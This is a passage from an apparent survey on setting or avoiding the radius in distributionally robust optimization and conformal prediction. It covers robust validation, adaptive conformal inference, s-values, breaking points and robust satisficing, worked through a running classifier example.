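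The excess disappears if the user caps each example's weight at 1/α times its original value instead of limiting the distance. The worst expected loss is then the average loss over the 10% of examples with the highest loss, which is 50% here. A user who cares only about groups can therefore choose α and doesn't need a radius.

Neither approach gives a useful certificate for very small groups, because all the mistakes might fall in one of them. The certified bound on a group's error rate is 100% whenever the overall error rate is at least α. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so a classifier needs an overall error rate below 0.85% to have any guarantee for an unnamed group of that size.

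The formula also applies only when the mix of cases changes. If the clinic uses a different scanner, its scans are not a group within the source distribution, and α gives no information about how far they are from it.

### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate the shift from differences within the validation data. They leave the model unchanged and use the radius to decide how cautious its predictions should be. The model outputs a set of possible labels for each input, and coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the right label.

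The standard way to build such sets is conformal prediction. Every label gets a score, which is high when the model assigns the label a low probability. To get 95% coverage from 10,000 validation examples, the user sorts the scores of the correct labels and takes roughly the 9,500th lowest as a threshold. The set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If new data come from the same distribution as the validation examples, coverage is at least 95% even with a poor model, though the sets are larger.

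Under a shift this guarantee fails, and the user needs a higher threshold. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case 95% quantile over an f-divergence ball is an ordinary quantile at a higher level that does not depend on the scores. For the chi-square divergence, the formula for the worst error applies with uncovered labels in place of mistakes. A threshold that covers a share β of the source covers at least β − √(r · β(1 − β)) of any distribution in the ball. The paper has an extra factor of two under the root, which matches the halved divergence. The table shows the β that keeps this worst case at 95%.

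| Radius r | Quantile level needed | Validation scores above the threshold, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 323 |
| 0.0526 | 98.1% | 188 |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 135 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 23 |
| 9 | 99.97% | 3 |

The smallest radius that covers a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% is 0.0526, and at that radius the user needs about the 98.1% quantile. At the radius for an unnamed 10% group, the three highest scores in the sample determine the threshold, so it depends mostly on chance.

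If the true distance is at most r, coverage on new data is at least 95% minus a term that shrinks as 1/n, and using a slightly higher quantile level removes this term. If the true distance is larger than r, coverage falls gradually. A threshold set for a radius of 0.0526 still gives at least 93.8% coverage at a distance of 0.1 and at least 84.5% at a distance of 1.

### Estimating the shift from validation data

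Cauchois and colleagues argue that if predictions vary a lot within the current data, one should expect similar variation in the future. They therefore search the validation data for regions where coverage is poor and choose a radius that restores it there. One of their two procedures works as follows:

1. Describe each input by a list of numbers and pick a random direction among them, such as a weighted sum of the patient's age and the scan's brightness.
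2. Consider every slab along that direction, meaning all inputs whose weighted sum lies between two limits. Keep only slabs that contain at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third.
3. For a given threshold, find the slab with the lowest coverage.
4. Repeat this for many directions, and take the lowest threshold at which the worst slab still has 95% coverage in, say, 95% of the directions.
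5. Convert the threshold into a radius. If it covers a share β of all validation examples, the radius is (β − 0.95)² / (β(1 − β)).

Suppose the worst slab contains the oldest third of the patients, and the threshold that covers 95% of them covers 98.1% of all patients. The radius is then about 0.0526. The oldest third could lie at a distance of 2 from the whole sample by the formula for groups, which is almost forty times the radius. The procedure gives a smaller number because it measures how much the scores differ between old and young patients, and the scores may differ far less than the patients do.

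The procedure guarantees 95% coverage in every sufficiently large slab for the chosen share of directions, up to an error that shrinks as 1/√n as the validation sample grows. Unlike a radius set by a confidence level, the estimated radius shrinks to zero only if the scores are equally high everywhere.

Sampling thousands of directions takes time, so the second procedure estimates one bad direction by regressing the scores on the inputs. It then searches only along that direction, on a separate part of the data. The procedure finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs and noise that grows in a single direction.

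### Results on new test sets

Cauchois and colleagues first tested the approach on nine small regression data sets, which they shifted by giving more weight to inputs far along the direction of greatest variation. Ordinary conformal intervals often missed the 95% target even under small shifts. With a fixed radius of 0.01, average coverage exceeded the target on five of the data sets where ordinary intervals had failed. In one of these, the divergence between the natural and shifted data was 3.65. A ball of radius 0.01 could be enough only because the shift in inputs barely affected the scores. (The paper mixes the two chi-square conventions, so its 0.01 may be 0.02 in the convention here.)

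A harder test used new test sets that Recht and colleagues had built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image classification benchmarks. They had carefully repeated the original collection procedure, but published models still made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images. Cauchois and colleagues trained a network on 70% of the original data, set the thresholds on the other 30%, and measured coverage on the new images. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%.

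A drop in coverage from 95% to 88% requires a chi-square distance of at least 0.07² / (0.05 × 0.95), or 0.10, and a drop from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.11. Both minimums are more than 250 times the 95% confidence radius for 10,000 examples, although the people who collected the new images were trying to avoid any shift. Even a hospital that expects no change might reasonably start with a radius of this size.

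Every version of the estimated radius raised coverage on the new images, and the sets were not much larger than the ordinary ones. The search in these tests used half-spaces, which have one limit instead of two. The result is encouraging because the shift in the new images probably did not resemble the shifts the procedures search for. But two benchmarks with shifts of about the same size are weak evidence that the method finds the right radius in general.

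The main objection is that validation data from the source contain no information about the target. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that Cauchois and colleagues do not observe any data for estimating the size of the shift. A hospital with one scanner and similar patients would get a small radius, and a hospital with five scanners a large one, even if only the first is about to replace its equipment. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating the shift "well-motivated, but still heuristic". The user must also choose the size of the smallest slab to protect, and a minimum of a tenth of the data would usually give a larger radius than a minimum of a third.

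### Differences between past environments

Data from several environments provide better evidence because they show how far the distribution has moved. In *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study policies that choose an action for each person, such as which letter to send a voter, using past data in which each person received only one action. They guard against every distribution within a KL ball, and for voting data they estimated its radius by holding out 20% of the cities. This differs from tuning on a held-out domain, where the user keeps whichever radius gives the best result.

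Their results on the voting data stopped being sensitive to the radius above 0.2, so a rough estimate may have been good enough. A radius of 0.2 nats allows a large shift. The mean of a normally distributed outcome could fall by 0.63 standard deviations, and the classifier's error rate could rise from 5% to about 24%. In a simulation at this radius, with three actions of different variability, the robust policy chose the most variable action less often than the ordinary policy did.

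Si and colleagues also bound the policy's regret, the gap between its worst-case reward and the best worst-case reward any policy could achieve. The bound shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend on the radius, so the user does not need to choose a small radius to limit sampling error.

The distance between two environments is hard to measure from samples. For continuous data, the chi-square and KL divergences between two samples are infinite, so the user must first group the data into categories. Even then, sampling error alone makes the measured distance positive. If a hospital sorts scans into 100 categories and has 200 scans from another hospital, the measured chi-square distance will be about 99/200, or 0.5, when the two hospitals' distributions are identical. If the only categories were whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, it would be about 0.005. Someone who wants to detect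 a shift of 0.0526 should therefore compare error rates instead of whole distributions, although that requires labels from the other hospital.

With several past environments, the user can also choose a better centre for the ball. Suppose equally large samples from two hospitals contain 10% and 30% hard cases. If 35% of cases are hard at the next hospital, its chi-square distance from the pooled data, where 20% are hard, is 0.14, but its distance from the second hospital is only 0.012. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, use this idea to guarantee coverage for every distribution within a given f-divergence of some mixture of the source domains. The radius then does not need to cover changes in the proportions of the domains, but the user must still choose it to cover all other changes.

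### Probabilities for each feature

People who work with the data often know which measurements are likely to change. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025) use this knowledge to set the distance that defines a Wasserstein ball. They were motivated by a model that predicts the risk of homelessness from surveys, where rewording a question changes the answers even though nobody's situation has changed.

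For each numerical feature, the user states how likely its value is to stay within some interval of its old value. For each categorical feature, she states how likely it is to stay the same. Historical data or expert judgment can supply these probabilities. The method assumes that numerical changes follow a Laplace distribution, the least committal choice given the stated probability, and uses these formulas:

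- The cost of moving a numerical feature by one unit is −ln(1 − ρ)/u, where ρ is the probability that it changes by at most u.
- The cost of changing a categorical feature with k possible values is ln(ρ(k − 1)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the probability that it stays the same.
- The radius is −ln θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means no robustness.

Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that recorded ages will be accurate to within two years and 60% sure that blood pressure readings will stay within 10 units. Smoking status has three values and an 80% chance of staying the same. The transport cost is then 1.15 per year of age, 0.092 per unit of blood pressure, and 2.08 for a change in smoking status. With θ = 0.5, the radius is 0.69, which lets the adversary change every patient's age by 0.6 years, every blood pressure by 7.6 units, or the smoking status of a third of the patients.

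Each cost is the negative logarithm of how likely the change is compared with no change. A radius of −ln 0.5 therefore permits shifts in which the changes to the examples are, on geometric average, at least half as likely as no change. This gives the radius a meaning that people outside statistics can discuss. It also makes a year of age comparable with a unit of blood pressure.

However, Sun and colleagues tried nine values of θ between 0.5 and 0.99 rather than estimating it. These values correspond to radii from 0.69 down to 0.01. Very small radii gave little protection, and very large ones made the model too conservative. Their largest gains over an ordinary Wasserstein ball were a 36% reduction in average calibration error and an 18% increase in average AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks cases.

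The test favoured their method because they created the shifted data by perturbing the features of 13 public data sets with the same probabilities they had used to set the costs. They also perturbed the data with probabilities up to 0.2 away from the assumed ones and report that the method kept its advantage. They chose the competing method's radius by cross-validation on source data, which tends to select a radius too small for a shift. The experiments therefore show that roughly correct knowledge of the shift is useful, but do not test whether experts or historical data can supply it.

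### Using the part of the shift that is visible

A hospital that is about to use a classifier usually has scans of its own patients but no diagnoses for them. It can therefore observe covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, but not Y|X shift, a change in the right answer for a given input. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, propose estimating the covariate shift and using a radius only for the Y|X shift.

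The method first trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. An input that looks three times as typical of the target as of the source gets a weight of 3. The method then computes a conformal threshold from the weighted validation scores, using a quantile level raised to allow for any Y|X shift within an f-divergence radius. The radius applies separately at each input.

Applying the same idea to error rates shows how much it can help. Suppose 10% of the source patients are old, and the classifier's error rate is 14% on old patients and 4% on young ones, for an average of 5%. At the new hospital, 30% of patients are old.

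- Reweighting alone predicts an error rate of 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 4% = 7%.
- Allowing a Y|X shift of chi-square radius 0.01 within each age group raises the worst case to 9.4%.
- A single ball large enough to include both changes needs a radius of 0.46, and its worst case is 19.8%.

The single ball has to allow for the possibility that the whole distance comes from changes that make predictions worse, although the hospital can see that most of it comes from a change in age. Ai and Ren therefore argue that a ball around the joint distribution can be too conservative.

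Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to n divided by one plus the chi-square distance between the input distributions, so with these weights 10,000 examples give about as much information about an average as 6,900 equally weighted ones. The weights may be wrong, but Ai and Ren prove that the resulting loss of coverage is at most proportional to the average error in the weights. They also give a version in which the loss depends on the product of this error and the error in a second estimate, so one good estimate can make up for a poor one.

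The weights are hard to estimate for images or text. Cauchois and colleagues consider reweighting by likelihood ratios "likely impossible in high-dimensional scenarios". Even perfect weights would not determine the radius for the Y|X shift, because unlabelled data cannot show that the correct labels have changed. A user can at least vary this radius, which no longer has to cover the shift in inputs, and see how the result changes.

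If labels arrive soon after each prediction, the user can keep correcting the threshold. Gibbs and Candès start with the quantile level for 90% coverage and adjust it after every prediction. With their step size of 0.005, a miss raises the level by 0.45 percentage points and a success lowers it by 0.05 points. The level therefore stays constant on average when one prediction in ten misses, which is the target rate.

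Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions the observed miss rate is within about 181/T of 10%, for any sequence of data. With one prediction per trading day, it takes about 72 years for this bound to fall to one percentage point. In practice the method adapted much faster. They used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. With a fixed level, coverage was far from 90% for long periods on several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

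The online method measures the effect of the shift directly and does not need a radius in advance. However, it guarantees coverage only on average over the long run, so 100% coverage in one year can make up for 80% in the next. The user must also choose the step size. According to a bound in the paper, the best step size is proportional to the square root of how fast the correct level changes, so the user still needs to estimate how quickly the data will move.

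### When the distance is known

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao et al., 2026) compares the two methods as ways to set a threshold on scores. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, while Wasserstein DRO adds to the threshold itself. If the source and target distributions differ, both methods need a known bound on the distance between them. So it matters how much a user would gain from knowing the distance exactly.

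Li and colleagues analyse this case for a Wasserstein ball. They bound the excess loss of the DRO decision, which is its expected loss on the target minus that of the best decision for the target. The shift term is L, the steepest slope of the loss, times the distance from the target to the ball. The penalty for a large radius is the most that the loss of the source-optimal decision can rise within the ball. The bound also has two terms that do not depend on the radius, namely the lowest achievable loss on the source minus that on the target, and a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n.

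The proof compares expected losses, so it does not require the ball around the sample to contain the source distribution. As a result, the statistical error does not have the exponent of 1/d, where d is the dimension, that makes whole-distribution Wasserstein radii so large in high dimensions. A user who knows the distance between source and target can therefore set r to that distance without adding a margin for sampling error.

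Up to r = d, a small increase in the radius reduces the shift term by L times the increase and raises the penalty by at most the same amount. Beyond d, a larger radius only loosens the bound, so the bound is lowest when the radius equals the true distance. In the paper's simulations of a seller with two products, the distance is the length of the change in average demand. If average demand moves from 50 units of each product to 53 and 54, the right radius is 5. The same radius also covers an equally large fall in demand, for which the seller should make the opposite adjustment.

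However, the bound gives no reason to prefer DRO to ERM when the distance is known. With unlimited source data, ERM finds the source-optimal decision. Because the target lies within distance d of the source, this decision's loss is higher on the target than on the source by at most the penalty at r = d. ERM therefore satisfies the same bound as DRO with the best radius. DRO also guarantees that no other decision has a lower worst-case loss in the ball.

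Li and colleagues also give an example in which a radius below 1 has no effect on the decision. The user chooses x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. In the source distribution, z is always 1, so ERM chooses x = 1 and has zero loss. Within a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the adversary can move z from 1 to 1 − r, which raises the loss to 1 − x(1 − r). For any r below 1, this worst-case loss is smallest at x = 1, so DRO returns the ERM decision. For r above 1, it is smallest at x = 0, where the loss is 1 whatever z is.

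The table shows what happens when z takes a single new value and the user sets the radius to the exact distance.

| New value of z | Distance | Loss of ERM | Loss of DRO | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

At a distance of 0.5, the exact radius gives a correct certificate of 0.5 but the same decision as a radius of zero. At a distance of 1.2, it lowers the loss from 1.2 to 1, but only by choosing x = 0, which makes the outcome irrelevant. A user who knew that z would rise to 2.2 could have chosen x = 0.45 and had no loss.

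## Reporting the breaking point instead of choosing a radius

The last way of handling the radius is to fix a loss that would be unacceptable and report the breaking point, which is the smallest shift that could cause that loss. The radius is then a result of the analysis rather than a choice made beforehand. This is useful in a hospital, for example, where staff can rarely say how far the data will shift but can usually say what error rate would make them stop using a classifier.

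### The smallest shift that causes 10% errors

Suppose an error rate of 10% is unacceptable for the classifier with 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples. The worst error in a chi-square ball of radius r is p + √(r · p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to the unacceptable error y and solving for r gives the breaking point:

r = (y − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = 0.05² / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0526

For a graded loss, the formula becomes (y − mean loss)² / variance of the loss. If the adversary would need negative weights to raise the mean loss to y, the true breaking point is larger, so the formula gives a conservative estimate.

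No distribution closer than 0.0526 has an error rate of 10%, but a larger shift may still be harmless.

The breaking point is also an estimate. The 95% interval for the classifier's error rate runs from 4.57% to 5.43%, which puts the breaking point between 0.041 and 0.068. With only 100 examples and five mistakes, the interval would reach about 11%, so the data could not rule out that the classifier's error rate is already above 10%.

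Different users tolerate different error rates, so it is better to report the whole curve. The developer computes the worst loss at many radii on held-out data and plots it against r. Each reader then finds their own unacceptable loss on the vertical axis and reads off the radius. For the classifier, some points on the curve are:

| Unacceptable error | Chi-square breaking point | KL breaking point (nats) |
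|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0021 | 0.0010 |
| 8% | 0.019 | 0.0081 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| 15% | 0.21 | 0.070 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 19 | 3.0 |

The curve matters even more when someone compares two models, because a single breaking point would hide that their ranking can depend on which loss is unacceptable. In the earlier example, model A has a loss of 0.3 everywhere, and model B has a worst-case loss of 0.2 + 0.3√r. If a loss of 0.4 is unacceptable, B breaks at a radius of 0.44 and A never breaks. If a loss of 0.25 is unacceptable, A fails before any shift occurs, while B stays below that loss up to a radius of 0.028.

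### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the idea to any statistical finding. They ask how far the distribution must move before an estimate, such as the effect of a treatment, reaches zero. The s-value is e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the nearest distribution where that happens from the original one. A value near 1 means a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and 0 means no reweighting could.

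When the quantity is the average of some variable Z, the s-value is the minimum over λ of the average of e^(λZ) on the sample. That is a search over one number, although the definition ranges over all distributions. The formula follows in two steps:

1. Take any reweighting Q under which Z averages zero. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the sample average of e^(λZ) is at least λ times the mean of Z under Q, minus the KL divergence of Q from the sample. The first term is zero, so e^(−KL) can never exceed the sample average of e^(λZ), whatever λ is.
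2. At the best λ, weighting each example in proportion to e^(λZ) gives a distribution under which Z averages zero and the two sides are equal.

For the classifier, let Z be the loss minus 0.10, so that Z averages zero when the error rate is 10%. The minimum is at λ = 0.75, where each mistake gets 2.1 times the weight of a correct answer. The s-value is 0.98, or e^(−0.0207).

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but acknowledge that any threshold should depend on the expected shift. As a general threshold for classifiers, 0.6 would be very strict. This classifier would pass only if its users could accept an error rate of about 38%. If they could accept at most 10%, a classifier would need an error rate of about 0.02% to pass.

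The s-value measures sensitivity only to reweighting the data, so it can make a fragile finding look safe. Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute it for Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same regression slope and the same p-value. The s-value is 0.63 for the data set that follows a curve, since weighting one side of the curve reverses the slope. It is 0 for the data set in which all but one of the points have the same x-value. The slope depends entirely on that one point, but no reweighting can bring the slope to zero.

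A single-variable version shifts the distribution of one variable and holds the distribution of everything else given that variable fixed. The calculation is the same, but uses the average of Z at each value of the variable in place of Z. Suppose again that 10% of patients are old and that the classifier errs on 14% of them and on 4% of the others. Its error rate reaches 10% when 60% of patients are old. That shift has a chi-square distance of 2.8, more than fifty times the general breaking point, and an s-value of 0.47. A shift in age alone cannot raise the error rate to 15%, because the rate is only 14% when every patient is old.

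Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied the single-variable version to an American employment programme from the 1970s with 722 participants. The programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. They found that a shift in the distribution of age, education or earlier earnings alone could reverse the sign. The sign does differ between two parts of the actual data, with an estimated effect of +$1,637 in a subset that other researchers had extracted and −$848 among the remaining participants.

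They then used the result to decide what to measure. Reweighting the participants to match the target group's average age, education and earlier earnings gave a better estimate of the effect in that group than the unadjusted figure.

### The stability measure

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, report the KL divergence itself. Their stability measure is the smallest KL divergence at which the expected cost reaches a threshold y. They estimate it as

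maximum over λ of [ λy − ln(average of e^(λ · cost)) ]

For the same threshold, this is minus the logarithm of the s-value, so the classifier's stability at 10% errors is 0.0207 nats.

Namkoong and colleagues tested this approach on a health survey of low-income Americans. Three models trained on 2015 data predicted whether a person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The researchers allowed shifts in only ten variables, such as employment and health status, and set the threshold at an error rate of 44%.

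| Model | Error on 2015 test data | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015 and the lowest stability. On data from later years, up to 2018, their performance fell substantially while that of the other two models stayed about the same. The trees relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, and the distribution of that variable changed a lot. The stability measure therefore identified the fragile model from 2015 data alone, which is good evidence that it can be useful.

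It was less reliable on finer comparisons. Logistic regression scored much higher than the random forest, but the two did about equally well in later years. Few people would set the limit of acceptable error at 44%. Namkoong and colleagues chose that threshold, about three times the boosted trees' test error, to compare the models, and they report that the boosted trees came last at every threshold from 28% to 50%.

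A high threshold also makes the measure hard to estimate, because the result depends on rare, very large losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses with roughly exponential tails. Once the threshold exceeds roughly twice the average loss, no estimator's error can shrink as fast as 1/√n in the worst case. At four times the average loss, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the 1/√n rate.

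### Groups instead of distances

A reader may find a share of the population easier to interpret than a distance. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) plot a model's worst loss over all groups that make up at least a fraction α of the data. The user first picks the attributes that may define a group, such as age and race. Each person has an expected loss given those attributes, and the worst loss is the average of these expected losses over the fraction α of people for whom they are highest. The breaking point, α*, is the smallest fraction at which this worst loss is still acceptable.

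The worst error depends heavily on which attributes can define a group. The table shows this error for the classifier in the running example, first when any set of examples can form a group and then when only age can define one.

| Smallest group (α) | Worst error, any group | Worst error, groups defined by age |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 20% | 8% |
| 16.7% | 30% | 10% |
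| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 5% | 100% | 14% |

With a limit of 10%, α* is 50% for arbitrary groups and 16.7% for groups defined by age. The first figure is too pessimistic for most purposes because the worst group contains every mistake, which would not be true of any hospital's patients. The second figure is reliable only if age is what changes.

The expected loss given a person's attributes is never observed, since each person contributes one right or wrong prediction. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore use one part of the data to fit a model that predicts the loss from the attributes. On the other part, they average the highest predicted losses and add the average of observed minus predicted loss for the same people. This correction gives the usual 1/√n precision even when the predicted losses converge more slowly.

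Their example is a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so checking each attribute separately would have missed the patients with the worst predictions. They based α on the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older, which made up 5% of the data.

### Training for a tolerable loss

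The same idea can guide training. Robust satisficing, the method of Long, Sim and Zhou, asks the user for a tolerable expected loss τ, which must be at least the loss that ERM achieves on the sample. It then finds the model with the smallest k for which

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k · (Wasserstein distance from Q to the sample)

holds for every distribution Q. Long, Sim and Zhou call k the fragility, the rate at which the loss can exceed the target as the data move away. The result is a certificate at every radius at once. If a loss of y is unacceptable, no distribution closer than (y − τ)/k can cause it.

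Li and colleagues work this out for the earlier example, in which the loss is |1 − xz| and z is always 1 in the source. With τ = 0.6, satisficing chooses x = 0.4 and has a fragility of 0.4. If z rises to 2.2, its loss is 0.12, compared with 1.2 for ERM and 1 for DRO with the exact radius. If z falls to 0.5, its loss is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for both ERM and DRO. Satisficing's breaking point is farther away than ERM's for a loss of 1.2 (a distance of 1.5 instead of 1.2) but closer for a loss of 0.8 (0.5 instead of 0.8).

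*Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies a related approach to decisions that must satisfy safety limits with high probability, such as power station schedules. The user states how much performance they will give up, and the optimizer finds the decision that satisfies the limits with the required probability for every distribution in the largest possible Wasserstein ball. An operator willing to pay 2% more than the cheapest schedule would learn the largest radius achievable within that budget.

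### When satisficing beats DRO

Li and colleagues compared satisficing with DRO by giving both methods the same partial information about the shift. When the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, their bounds favour DRO, which can use the size directly as its radius. In simulations with 500 random directions, DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall.

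In the opposite case, the user knows the direction, say that demand will rise, and has to guess the size. DRO then uses the distance to the guessed target as its radius. Satisficing sets τ to the loss that the ERM decision would have under the guessed target. Here satisficing has the better bound if the guess is low enough:

guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

where L is the steepest slope of the loss. If k is 40% of L, the guess must be at most 60% of the true distance. The reason is that DRO offers no protection beyond its radius, so the loss can grow at the full rate L there, while satisficing limits the growth to k at any distance. When the guess is correct or too high, the bounds don't settle which method is better.

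Li and colleagues' simulation of ten stores shows a similar pattern. The stores order stock in advance and can later transfer it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Satisficing cost less than DRO when the guessed rise in demand was far too small. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO overstocked and did worse than both satisficing and ERM. At 20, satisficing ordered too much and DRO could cost less.

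The result is hard to use as a rule for choosing a method, because a user who knew the guess was 40% too low would raise it. It is better seen as an argument for satisficing when people tend to underestimate shifts. Satisficing also loses some of its appeal in this comparison, because τ comes from a guess about the shift rather than from what the user can tolerate.

### Reading the radius off a penalty

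Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, offer another way to avoid choosing a radius. They fix a penalty γ, and an adversary changes each example to maximize its loss minus γ times the size of the change, usually measured as squared distance. The model trains on the changed examples. Afterwards, the user computes the average size of the changes, r̂, which is the radius reached.

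The certificate follows from a short argument:

1. However an adversary moves an example, its loss minus γ times the cost is at most the maximum found for that example.
2. For any distribution whose average transport cost from the sample is at most r, the expected loss is therefore at most the average of these maxima plus γr.
3. At r = r̂, this bound equals the average loss on the altered examples. Those examples lie within the ball themselves, so the bound is exact there.

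Suppose a regression with one feature has a coefficient of 1 and a mean squared error of 100, and γ is 3. The adversary moves each feature value by half the size of its prediction error, which makes every error 1.5 times as large. The mean squared error rises to 225, and the average squared move, r̂, is 25. At any other radius r, the bound is 150 + 3r. It is nearly exact close to r̂. At r = 16, for example, it gives 198 when the true worst case is 196. It is looser farther away, and at r = 100 it gives 450 when the true worst case is 400.

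This method requires choosing γ instead of r, which is no easier. In the example, a γ of 1 or less would let the adversary raise the loss without limit. If the model's mean squared error falls to 25, the same γ gives a radius of only 6.25, much as the radius shrinks under a fixed KL penalty. For a neural network, the adversary's search is reliable only when γ is large enough to make the problem concave, and a large γ usually means a small radius. With a smaller γ, the search may miss the worst alteration, which would make the certificate too low.

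### The dispute over info-gap decision theory

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty, also starts from an estimate and a minimum acceptable outcome. The preferred decision is the one that still meets that minimum under the largest error in the estimate. Engineers have applied the theory to cracked beams and buildings in earthquakes, and conservation biologists have applied it to the protection of an endangered parrot.

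Moshe Sniedovich objects that such an analysis examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and the distance to failure measured from it is likely to be wrong too. He also argues that info-gap is a form of worst-case analysis, although Ben-Haim presents it as an alternative.

The objection also applies to distributions. Suppose classifier A reaches a 10% error rate when 60% of patients are old, and classifier B reaches it when 60% of scans take place at night. In the hospital's sample, 10% of patients are old and 30% of scans take place at night. The chi-square breaking points are 2.8 for A and 0.43 for B, so A looks much safer. But if the sample is unrepresentative and the true shares are 40% old patients and 10% night scans, the breaking points for the same classifiers are 0.17 for A and 2.8 for B, which reverses the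 ranking.

Defenders of info-gap reply that the estimate is the best one available, so it is still worth knowing how wrong it can be before the decision fails. This is reasonable when the estimate comes from data similar to what the user will meet. For example, a hospital that will keep serving the same city can learn something from a breaking point measured on last year's scans. The reply is weaker when the user has little reason to trust the estimate. Namkoong and colleagues say their measure works best when the data contain diverse observations, which amounts to requiring a good estimate.

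Sniedovich's second point is correct for the breaking points described here but is a less serious objection. A breaking point of 0.0526 at 10% errors and a certificate of 10% at a radius of 0.0526 are the same point on the same curve, so the breaking point is also a worst-case analysis. Its advantage is practical, because people find it easier to name an intolerable error rate than a chi-square distance.

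### Judging whether 0.0526 is large

However, the reader still has to decide whether 0.0526 is a lot. Namkoong and colleagues ask for a loss because, they argue, people typically can't reason on the scale of distribution shifts, but the resulting breaking point is on that same scale. Readers can rank two models by their breaking points without judging how large a shift is, but they need that judgment to decide whether to deploy one of them.

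The usual way to judge a breaking point is to compare it with shifts that have already happened. Namkoong and colleagues compare this to the debate over smoking, where researchers accepted that smoking causes lung cancer partly because a hidden factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain the link. By a similar standard, 0.0526 is small, since even the repeated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were at least 0.10 from the originals. A shift of that size could raise the classifier's error rate above 10% if it affected the cases the classifier gets wrong.

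A benchmark must measure the same kind of change as the breaking point, which here means a change in the error rate, not in the mix of scans. It often helps to report the distribution at the breaking point as well as its distance. Hardly anyone can judge a chi-square distance of 2.8, but a hospital manager can look up whether 60% of the patients at any nearby hospital are old.

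## Whether one distance can describe a real shift

A shift needs a chi-square distance of at least 0.0526 to double the error rate of the classifier with 5% errors, but many shifts of that size do much less harm. The table gives four ways the next hospital could differ from the sample, each with a chi-square distance of 0.0526 if nothing else changes.

| Change at the next hospital | Error rate |
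|---|---|
| The scans that the classifier misreads become twice as common | 10% |
| The share of old patients rises from 10% to 16.9% (14% errors on old patients, 4% on the rest) | 5.7% |
| The share of chest scans rises from 50% to 61.5% (5% errors on chest scans and on all others) | 5% |
| The scans that the classifier misreads disappear | 0% |

The radius limits how far the data may move, but not in which direction. A certificate of 10% is correct for all four hospitals but close to the truth for only one. Defenders of a single distance accept this because a certificate only has to be an upper bound. Critics argue that a set that does not distinguish between kinds of shift gives loose certificates and does not lead to better models.

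The Wasserstein distance has the same limitation. Li and colleagues simulate two products with average demand of 50 units each. Each missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and each leftover unit costs 1. The best order is about 51 units of the first product and 52 of the second, with an expected cost of about 5.5. A 16-unit change in average demand for either product gives a Wasserstein distance of 16, but the expected cost of that order becomes about 47 if demand for the first product rises, 73 if demand for the second rises, and 20 if demand for either falls.

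DRO mainly protects against shortages of the second product, because they cost more. It could improve on ERM when demand rose mainly for that product, but with a large radius it did worse when demand rose mainly for the first.

Li and colleagues had to restrict the ball to normal distributions with a fixed covariance to get even this result. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball adds the radius times the steepest slope of the loss to the average loss that ERM minimizes. Here the shortage costs set that slope, which is the same whatever the seller orders, so DRO would choose the same order as ERM.

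### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

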